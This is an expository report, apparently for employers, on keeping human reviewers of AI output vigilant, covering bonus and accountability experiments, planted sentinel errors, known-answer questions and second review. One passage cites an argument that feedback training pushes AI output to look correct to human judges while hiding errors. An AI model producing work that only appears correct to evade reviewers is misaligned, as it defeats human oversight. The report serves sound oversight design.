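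For the example team, the weaker AI is a bad choice because, even with careful reviewers checking everything, it lets through twice as many errors as the better AI does with no checking. Since reviewers catch 80% of errors, a weaker AI with checking lets through fewer errors than a better one without it only if the weaker AI makes fewer than five times as many, and the employer still has to pay for the checking. A weaker AI is the right choice mainly when its errors are much easier to spot or do much less harm. A somewhat weaker AI may also help if it uses information that the reviewer doesn't have, as Alex Moehring points out in the same Wharton discussion.

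An AI with predictable weak spots is usually a much better option. In the table, the error rate in the weak spots is 1.8%, so a bounty of about $208 is enough to make checking them worthwhile. Checking the other 19,000 items too would take $57,000 more effort and catch only 1.6 more errors, at about $36,000 each. That makes sense only if those errors are extremely damaging.

Agarwal and colleagues tested letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sending people the rest. With GPT-4o, the best policy sent people 45.5% of the statements and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. From their measurements of human performance, they predicted that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would receive 13.9% of the statements and add only 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%.

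The participants were members of the public, and the measure weighted all errors equally, so specialists who check dangerous actions might add more than these participants did. The approach also depends on the AI's confidence predicting its mistakes well. People still need to check random samples of the cases where the AI is confident to find new weak spots.

**No human check** is the right choice when errors are cheap or easy to undo and reviewers can't predict where they will occur. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, this includes any work where a missed error costs less than $3,750. The employer can spend the savings on backups and faster repairs. This option isn't available where the law requires human oversight. The employer shouldn't keep a reviewer just for appearances, because other people may take fewer precautions if they think somebody is checking.

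If errors are unpredictable and a miss could cost $1 million, full checking is worth far more than the $3 of effort it takes per item. The employer then needs a way to reward careful work in the many weeks when the AI makes no errors for reviewers to catch.

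## What bonuses and accountability did in experiments

The pay schemes priced so far assume that reviewers will check if checking pays enough, and that people who try harder find more errors. Researchers have tested both assumptions with real money, and have also tried holding people accountable for their decisions. The results conflict, partly because researchers paid people for different things.

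### Rewards and the decline in attention

In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues showed people photographs that faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. Everyone started each task with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, which could supposedly appear at any time. It always appeared after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the ten minutes before it.

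People performed better overall in both versions than in an unpaid version from the team's earlier study. But with the small losses, sensitivity (d′) still fell by 0.08 a minute in the first group of 18 people. When the same people went on to the version with one large loss, it fell by only 0.01 a minute, which is indistinguishable from no decline.

Practice seems to matter too. The large loss prevented a decline in all three groups that had already done the task once, but in only one of the two groups that had not. Each group had about 18 people, so the exact conditions under which a large loss prevents a decline are uncertain.

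Esterman and colleagues think the difference comes from how much people still have to lose. Halfway through the version with small losses, only about $9 remains at stake, whereas in the version with one large loss, the full $18 remains at stake until the decisive mountain appears. This fits the idea that people direct attention to whatever seems most worthwhile. A study they cite by Hopstaken and colleagues also fits this idea. In that study, performance declined over two hours and recovered when the researchers offered a reward.

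If this explanation is right, a bonus that depends on one unpredictable item could keep a reviewer more alert than small payments spread over the shift. This would work only if the reviewer doesn't find out when that item has passed and the employer knows its right answer.

Threatening people with losses doesn't seem to make them more attentive than offering equal gains. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* (Massar, Pu and colleagues, 2020), 30 people pressed a button as soon as a counter started running. In one run they earned 10 cents for each response faster than their own unpaid median. In another they started with $8 and lost 10 cents for each response slower than that median. They beat the median about 60% of the time in both runs, and neither rule stopped them from slowing down over ten minutes.

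Participants were, however, more willing to choose a longer task to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount. A second experiment with 30 other people confirmed both results. Fines might persuade reviewers to accept longer shifts without making them any more alert.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

Staying alert is only part of the job when an AI has already proposed an answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept that answer or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting pays at least as well when

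P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $10, and solving takes $3 of effort. The last term is then 0.15, so someone who would be right 90% of the time is better off accepting the AI's answer whenever it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Even a person who knows all these probabilities can rely on the AI more than the employer would want. In the model, a bonus of λ/P_H for each correct independent answer, or $3.33 here, removes this excess reliance.

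The researchers tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. Participants in all three groups could each earn at most £1.80 in performance pay.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
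| Extra for solving it correctly | None | 3p on any picture | 6p if the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus nearly eliminated open reliance on the AI, but much of that reliance seems to have continued in hidden form. People chose to solve a picture themselves, entered the answer the AI had just shown them, and collected the bonus. One wrote that when the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". Some of the matching answers must have been honest, since a person working alone will often reach the same answer as the AI.

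The targeted bonus directed effort more usefully. People offered it accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the pictures that carried a bonus and 45% of those that did not. On pictures that humans usually classify better than the AI, their accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under ordinary pay.

The overall gain in accuracy is much less convincing. Holstein and colleagues report that it is statistically significant after weighting the participants, but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With groups of 60, a difference that small would ordinarily be well within what chance produces. The targeted group also worked more slowly, and averaged about 15.4 correct answers per person (accuracy multiplied by pictures finished), compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. A targeted bonus therefore makes more sense when the employer needs to avoid errors than when it mainly needs volume.

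Having reviewers judge first, before they see the AI's answer, would make this kind of copying harder.

### A large bonus for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much larger bonus for work closer to real review. Raters recruited online by Google DeepMind checked whether sentences from the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual raters averaged 75.1%.

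On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's judgement for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested how much of the AI's work to show the raters. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

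| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. The reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right, but misled them badly when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no detectable difference, and neither did a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

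To test the effect of pay, Jain and colleagues offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Accuracy on the difficult sentences went from 67.3% to 68.9% without AI help and from 73.3% to 72.4% with quotations, but both differences could be due to chance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The only hopeful result was that unassisted raters with a bonus were more accurate on sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), though the difference was only just statistically significant.

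Raters with a bonus also spent longer on each sentence, so the money apparently bought effort that did little for accuracy.

The payment rule may have been part of the problem. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the 80% target over six ratings, but only a 16% chance over 14, which is about an hour's work. Such a rater would do best to stop early. Over 14 ratings, improving from 70% to 75% raises the chance of a bonus by 12 percentage points, which is worth only about seven minutes' pay.

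In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Practice probably explains much of the gain, though better raters may also have been more likely to return. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An employer who chooses a display by testing it on new reviewers should test it again once those reviewers have experience.

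### A small prize and laborious corrections

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and inserted the errors. Everyone received £1.95 for ten tables, and half could win another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

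The prize had no meaningful effect. For an average participant, it was worth 7.5p for about nine minutes of checking, and many may have assumed they wouldn't win. Trying harder may also not have helped much. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

Half the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than those who only had to mark a figure as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%) because the two changes offset each other.

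That is a bad tradeoff for the example team, because missing a dangerous command usually does much more harm than delaying a harmless one. If reviewers must write a page explaining every flag, they will probably let some doubtful items through. The employer could let reviewers flag an item with one click and ask them for details only after a colleague has taken a quick look.

Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than the prize did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, though they also raised more false alarms. This may be a reason to include some sceptics on a team. A survey of attitudes would be harder to use in hiring, because applicants would soon learn which answers the employer wanted.

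### Experiments in which higher stakes helped

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, the 114 participants followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more.

The same researchers found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes and helped on hard ones, and simpler explanations helped more. This seems to conflict with the finding that the AI's reasoning made Google DeepMind's raters perform worse. But anyone can test a route through a maze by following it, whereas someone reading a summary of evidence has to trust whoever wrote it. Employers should probably judge an explanation by how much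 checking it saves, not by how convincing it sounds.

Even ten cents an answer can change behaviour. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about tiny visual details in films and deliberately used an AI that was nearly always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and could decline to answer at no cost.

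When people had access to the AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another, and from 7% to 14% in the third. In the first two, people could choose whether to consult the AI, and the stakes led them to consult it less often. But people without the AI got between 27% and 33% right in those two experiments, so the payments restored only part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

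The payments did even less to make people admit ignorance. In the second of these experiments, people with the AI declined to answer 2% of the time without stakes and 8% with them. For people without the AI, the rates were 32% and 41%. An employer who wants reviewers to report uncertainty should avoid penalising it, but can't expect a small fine for wrong answers to make them do so.

Shaw and Nave found a similar limit in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people solving reasoning puzzles. In the first, an accurate AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Another experiment added feedback and payment for each item. These changed overall performance, but a faulty AI still made people less accurate.

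### Why some bonuses worked and others didn't

The size of a bonus explains less of its effect than an employer might expect. A bonus of ten cents an answer changed what people did, while a bonus of an hour's pay barely changed accuracy. A prize worth 7.5p on average may have been too small to work, but a small bonus can't explain the Google DeepMind result.

A better explanation is that the results depended on whether extra effort could improve the answer. Someone working on a maze can trace the route again, and the people answering film questions could do better just by ignoring the AI. The fact-checkers spent more time on each sentence without getting many more right, probably because they lacked the skill to judge conflicting sources. A bonus might therefore help a reviewer who skips items, but not one who can't recognise the errors.

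An employer can test this before paying any bonuses by having several reviewers check a set of items with known answers, then a comparable set with twice as much time and clear instructions to use it. If they catch no more errors the second time, the employer should spend the money on training or better tools.

The choice of which items earn a bonus also matters. In the picture experiment, the flat bonus paid people to solve problems the AI had already solved, while the targeted bonus drew them to the pictures where they could contribute most. This supports limiting the example team's bounty to items where the AI is known to be weak.

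The form of payment may also have mattered. Paying for each correct answer produced some improvement in the maze and film experiments, while the 80% target and the prize for the top tenth did not. People who are far from a target or sure to reach it have little reason to try harder. But the experiments also differed in task and difficulty, so nobody can yet tell how much the form of payment contributed.

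### Holding people accountable

Holding people accountable costs less than paying them a bonus, and researchers studying cockpit automation tried it in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes the problem they wanted to solve. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a monitoring aid that failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

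On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check it.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*). In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in a combat simulation. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the researchers held accountable.

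Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that could be because careful people tend to feel responsible.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar failure in hiring. Reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

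One possible reason for the difference is that professionals already know they are responsible, so a reminder adds nothing. Students in a laboratory normally have nobody to answer to, so accountability changes their situation more. If so, an employer would gain little from adding "you are responsible for this decision" to an approval screen.

Asking reviewers to explain particular approvals might do more, though these experiments did not test this. When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, a careful reviewer on the example team misses an error only about every ten weeks, so there are few missed errors to discuss, but there are almost 2,000 approvals a month to ask about. If a reviewer leaves a quarter of items unread, five randomly chosen approvals have a 76% chance of including at least one unread item. At 15 minutes per approval, asking all ten reviewers about five approvals each would take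 12.5 hours a month in total. Reviewers would need to make brief notes as they work, because otherwise they could read the item for the first time just before the conversation.

### From an hour to several months

Nearly all of these experiments used sessions of about an hour or less. The picture task took five minutes, the attention tasks about ten, and the simulated flights a little over an hour. A bonus that is exciting for ten minutes may feel like ordinary income after three months. Over months, reviewers also have time to learn how to game the rule, which some participants in the picture experiment did within five minutes.

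Errors were also far more common than in most real review. The fact-checkers' AI was wrong about 40% of the difficult sentences, and the AI in the film experiments was almost always wrong, so people had frequent chances to benefit from being careful. A careful reviewer on the example team would go weeks without catching an error once the AI was wrong on only 1 item in 1,000. The experiments therefore can't show whether a bonus would overcome incentive collapse.

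An employer could run a longer trial by giving half the team a bonus one month and the other half the next. Suppose the bonus raises the detection rate from 70% to 80%. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, each half of the team would encounter about 100 errors a month. The improvement could still be chance after one month but would probably be clear after three or four. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the same trial would take about ten times as long, and someone would still have to find every error the reviewers missed.

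## Planting known errors to measure and reward detection

An employer can plant errors, also called sentinel tasks, in the work a reviewer checks. Because the employer knows where these errors are, it can count how many the reviewer catches and misses, even when the AI itself rarely fails. It can then pay the reviewer for care without paying for the AI's accuracy.

### The procedure

The employer first collects errors that the AI could plausibly make. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk, or reusing real AI mistakes that somebody has corrected. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, is a useful model for altering outputs. The researchers planted general, mathematical, numerical and citation errors at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. They spread each paper's 12 errors over three copies,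 so that no copy contained too many, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms.

Software then plants the errors at random, with the same small chance for every item. With a fixed quota of 40 a month, a reviewer who had counted 40 by the third week could stop reading. Reviewers should know the planting rate and the bonus in advance, since the bonus can only motivate people who know about it.

The review tool records whether the reviewer flags the item. If they do, it should immediately tell them that the error was planted, so they don't spend half an hour writing it up. It should also show them the planted errors they approved, because those are the ones they can learn from.

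Finally, the software discards the altered version, whatever the reviewer decided, and sends the original for review. A different person should check the original, since someone who has just found the planted error may assume the rest is fine. If the example team plants errors in 2% of its items, or about 40 per reviewer each month, these extra checks take the team about 27 hours a month.

### Why the cost doesn't rise as the AI improves

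Accuracy-based pay becomes so expensive because a careful check changes the result only when the AI is wrong. With planted errors, the employer decides how often that happens. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, each item has a chance ρ of containing a planted error, and a reviewer who catches one earns a bonus b. The reviewer chooses the level of effort e at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is the satisfaction the reviewer gets from the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the detection rate, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on the reviewer. The left side is the expected reward for trying slightly harder, and the reviewer stops adding effort when that reward no longer exceeds the burden. The AI's error rate does not appear in the condition.

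On the example team, a check is all or nothing. It costs $3 of effort and catches 80% of errors, so with errors planted in 2% of items, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer if

0.02 × 0.8 × bonus ≥ $3

The bonus therefore has to be $187.50 for each planted error caught. A careful reviewer catches about 32 of the 40 errors planted each month and earns $6,000, or about $3 per item reviewed. The pay is the same whether the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100 or 1 in a million. Accuracy-based pay would cost more than a hundred times as much.

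Unlike a bounty for real errors, this bonus doesn't need resetting when the AI's error rate changes.

Planting more errors makes reviewers' income steadier but takes more preparation time. The table assumes that each planted error takes 15 minutes to write and verify.

| Share of items with a planted error | Bonus per catch | Planted errors per reviewer per month | Typical variation around the $6,000 monthly average | Hours to prepare errors for the team |
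|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $750 | 10 | $2,100 | 25 |
| 2% | $187.50 | 40 | $1,050 | 100 |
| 5% | $75 | 100 | $660 | 250 |

It makes sense to pay the same bonus for a confirmed real error as for a planted one, because real errors are the catches that matter most. At 1 real error in 1,000 items, this adds only about $300 a month per reviewer. As with bounties for real errors, the employer also needs to charge reviewers for false alarms so that they don't flag everything.

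Planting known errors removes the excess cost of motivating reviewers, but the employer must still pay as much for their effort. If a missed error does too little damage to justify that effort, the employer would do better to drop both the check and the planting.

### How many planted errors it takes to judge a reviewer

Planting known errors exposes, within days, a reviewer who clicks through items without checking them. In a week of 500 items, that reviewer misses all ten or so planted errors, which a careful reviewer would do about once in ten million weeks.

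Telling a good reviewer from a slightly better one takes far longer. The table shows the range of true detection rates consistent with a score of 80%, using 95% Wilson intervals.

| Scores from | Planted errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one month | 40 | 65% to 90% |
| One reviewer, three months | 120 | 72% to 86% |
| One reviewer, one year | 480 | 76% to 83% |
| Whole team, one month | 400 | 76% to 84% |
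| Whole team, three months | 1,200 | 78% to 82% |

If all ten reviewers had a true detection rate of exactly 80%, the best would typically score about 90% in a given month and the worst about 70%, so ranking them would mostly reward luck. In about one month in eight, a reviewer with a true rate of 70% would outscore a colleague with a true rate of 80%. With three months of scores combined, the chance of this falls to about 3%.

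The team's monthly score is precise enough to show whether a new shift pattern or a better display has made a large difference. However, the team's intervals are correct only if reviewers see different errors. If all ten see the same 40, a few unusually hard ones will lower everybody's score, and the true interval will be wider.

A score also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan point out that when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty in sensitivity (d′) comes from the correct items. In their example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct items measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of correct items to 400, which is much easier than adding convincing errors, reduces the standard error to 0.16.

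### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted errors to test the people who screen baggage. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. The screener then examines the bag again without the fake image, or staff investigate the bag if no image was added. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their scores.

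In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Scores needed an average of 125 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

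If the example team's reviewers differ as much as those screeners did, scores from a month of 40 planted errors would have a reliability of only about 0.43. The employer would need more than five months of scores before using them to order someone into retraining.

The screeners' scores rose over the four years, which made it harder to tell the best screeners from the good ones. By the last six months, it took 189 fake threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognise the images, but it was impossible to tell which from the data. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

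The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found the item in 79% of nearly 1,200 tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores reflected real ability. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many real threats get through.

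Covert tests are too infrequent to replace planted images. Screeners in the study averaged about 2.5 each over the four years. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, warned against using such tests as the only measure of an individual screener's performance. But covert tests check everything from the X-ray image to the search by hand. They also counter a side effect of threat image projection, in which a screener who learns that an image contains no fake threat may conclude that the bag is safe.

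An employer could occasionally run a similar test on AI review by sending a planted error through the normal approval process, with no automatic message to reveal it. This would show whether a flag stops a release. Somebody who knows about the error would have to stand by to cancel the release if nobody else does.

### Known-answer questions in data labelling

Companies that pay many people to label data add questions with known answers, often called gold questions, to the work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes this as a common way to estimate how much to trust each worker. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so some researchers propose generating them from earlier answers that proved correct.

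The same survey cites evidence that the method is most vulnerable when one answer is much more common than the others. This is normal in AI review, where "approve" may be right 99.9% of the time. If an employer chose known-answer questions at random from ordinary items, a reviewer who approved everything without checking would get nearly all of them right. Yin and colleagues' proof that accuracy-based pay fails also applies here. To reward checking, the employer has to use questions whose known answer is that the AI was wrong.

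*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 2,000 items, that is about 45, close to the 40 the example team plants.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied annotators who choose the better of two AI answers to provide training data for language models. They argue that known-answer questions must have indisputable answers and look like the rest of the work. With 90 annotators recruited online, they compared these disguised questions with obvious ones containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the known-answer questions right were more accurate on their other work than those who got any wrong, and the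 gap was larger for the disguised questions. Disguised questions therefore seem better at identifying careless annotators, though the experiment does not show that they made anyone more careful.

Liu and colleagues also analysed a bonus for passing a test made up of such questions. As the number of questions grows, luck affects the result less, so a worker can safely put in only enough effort to score just above the pass mark. A fixed payment for each planted error caught avoids this problem because each additional catch earns the same amount.

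### Planted errors in reviews of AI work

Researchers have begun to use planted errors on people who review AI output. For example, Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into its testers' permission prompts.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten measures. The reviewers then saw an AI's scores, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. Given one planted score and one correct score chosen at random, the reviewers' agreement ratings would identify the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers clearly did not accept everything, but an employer could not rely on them to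 stop most bad scores.

Eight of the 34 planted errors were unusable, because the reviewers did not clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. If a bonus had depended on those eight, some people would have lost money for a defensible judgement. An employer should check that at least two people agree on the answer to a planted error before using it.

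Neither experiment lasted for months or paid people for each planted error they caught. Yin and colleagues have tested their payment scheme only on simulated workers. In one simulation, the workers made only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort the employer expected, and the scheme still produced more precise data than the alternatives. This suggests that the scheme can tolerate small mistakes in setting the bonus, but the simulated workers could not share tips or get fed up. The airport data are good evidence that planted errors can measure detection, but the case for paying people based on the results is still mostly theoretical.

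### Errors that look planted or are too easy

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images containing fake threats. About a third looked wrong. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for the flaws instead of for weapons.

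Suppose reviewers on the example team can recognise half of the planted errors at a glance. Only about 1% of the items that look ordinary then contain a planted error, so a check that costs $3 earns about $1.50 on average. A self-interested reviewer will flag the 20 obvious errors, collect $3,750 and leave the other items unread. To make reading them worthwhile again, the employer would have to raise the bonus to about $371. The monthly cost per reviewer would rise to about $13,400, more than half of it for errors that take no care to find. If reviewers can recognise every planted error, no bonus will get them to read the rest.

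Reviewers can also tell each other about planted errors. Labelling platforms have found that this risk is greatest when the employer reuses a small pool of errors. Showing each error to only one or two people prevents most of this, but the employer then has to prepare many more errors. An employer who reuses errors can compare how often reviewers catch them on first appearance with how often they catch them later. If the team catches 80% of new errors and 95% of reused ones, reviewers are probably recognising the reused ones.

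The difficulty of planted errors matters less for motivating reviewers than for measuring how well they detect errors. Yin and colleagues point out that planting errors that are easy to correct can still reward care, as long as finding them takes the same reading as finding real ones. But a reviewer's score on easy errors will overstate how many real ones they catch.

Reusing the AI's past mistakes makes planted errors look natural, but the test can still overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because the pool contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Their true detection rate is 60%. Three-quarters of the errors they catch are obvious, so if the employer plants the caught errors in later work, the same reviewers will score 75%.

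The gap between planted and real errors may widen as AI systems improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-generated research to look correct to human judges, and that the remaining errors will be ones human reviewers are unlikely to catch. An employer can make the planted errors harder to catch by including real errors that were found only after approval or by a much slower audit.

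Employers should also plant omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review the papers. Together, the systems caught 93. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may do better, but when a safety check is missing, they too have nothing odd on the page to notice.

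### Resentment and escaped errors

People may resent an employer who sets traps for them, particularly if their pay depends on the result. An employer can avoid some of this resentment by being open about the scheme, since only the location of the planted errors has to stay hidden. Reviewers need to know that the errors exist, how common they are and what catching one is worth. It would also help to let reviewers challenge a planted error they think is correct, and to base warnings on several months of scores, never on a single miss. There is little evidence on how reviewers feel about such schemes over months, so an employer should ask them.

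A planted error that reaches customers would be much worse than a resentful reviewer. Even a careful team misses 20% of planted errors, so the ten reviewers would approve about 80 of them each month. If real errors occur in 1 of every 1,000 items, the reviewers would miss about four of those a month. If the software then failed to remove 5% of the planted errors they approved, about four more errors would get through, doubling the total.

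Planted errors therefore need to be removed whether or not the reviewer notices them. The altered version should exist only in the review tool, with no connection to the system that publishes code or runs commands, so that approving a planted dangerous command does nothing. Each day, someone should check that the number of errors removed equals the number planted. Developers also need to keep graders' answers to planted items out of the training data for the next model.

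### Separating the effects of rarity and pay

Planting errors could improve detection even without a bonus, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 16% of targets that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports a similar pattern in breast screening, where readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found when half the cases contained cancer.

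Planting errors in 2% of items probably captures only a little of this benefit. At the team's original error rate, it raises the share of wrong items from 1% to about 3%. The miss rate would then fall from 30% to between 23% and 27%, depending on how one interpolates between Wolfe's figures for 1% and 10%. Lowering it to 16% would require planting errors in about 9% of items, and someone has to prepare each planted error, remove it and check the original item a second time.

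Tests of planting errors without paying people to catch them have had mixed results. Extra targets with known answers reduced misses in one recent search experiment, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Errors at the start of a session also don't seem to make people more careful for the rest of it. Beck and colleagues found that people who met three errors at the beginning checked the later figures in almost the same way as everyone else.

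An employer can measure the effects of error frequency and the bonus separately by running three arrangements for two months each: errors in 0.5% of items with no bonus, errors in 2% with no bonus, and errors in 2% with the bonus. The difference between the first two comes mainly from errors being more common, though reviewers also get more feedback when they meet more planted errors. The difference between the last two comes from pay. With ten reviewers, a change in the detection rate from 70% to 80% at either step is unlikely to be due to chance. If most of the improvement comes before the bonus starts, the employer can keep planting errors, drop the bonus, and save up to $6,000 a month per reviewer.

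## Checking reviewers by second review and comparison with peers

An employer can plant an error only if somebody already knows the right answer. Planted errors therefore cannot test reviewers on many judgements, such as whether a research plan is sound or which of two answers is more helpful, or on kinds of error that nobody has thought of. The employer can still compare reviewers with one another, mainly through second review, an independent check of an item that another reviewer has already judged.

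### Choosing the items and settling disagreements

When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, the example team's careful reviewers approve about 40 wrong items a month, or roughly 1 in 500 approvals. A colleague who rechecks 1,000 random approvals will spend 67 hours and encounter about two of those errors. If the team can use past experience or an AI monitor to pick out 1,000 approvals that contain half of the missed errors, the colleague will encounter 20 errors in the same 67 hours and should catch about 16.

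Choosing which approvals to recheck by risk finds far more errors than choosing at random, but the employer learns nothing about the approvals left out, and reviewers may learn which items nobody rechecks. A random sample solves both problems. If the whole team stopped reading, 1,000 random approvals would contain about ten errors instead of two, a large enough difference to notice. An employer who can afford both should do some of each.

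The employer must also decide what to do when two reviewers disagree. The next table compares four rules over a month of 20,000 items with 200 errors. Each reviewer catches 80% of errors, wrongly flags 0.4% of correct items, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 160 | 79 |
| Reject the item if either of two reviewers flags it | 192 | 158 |
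| Reject the item only if both flag it | 128 | Fewer than 1 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 179 | 1 |

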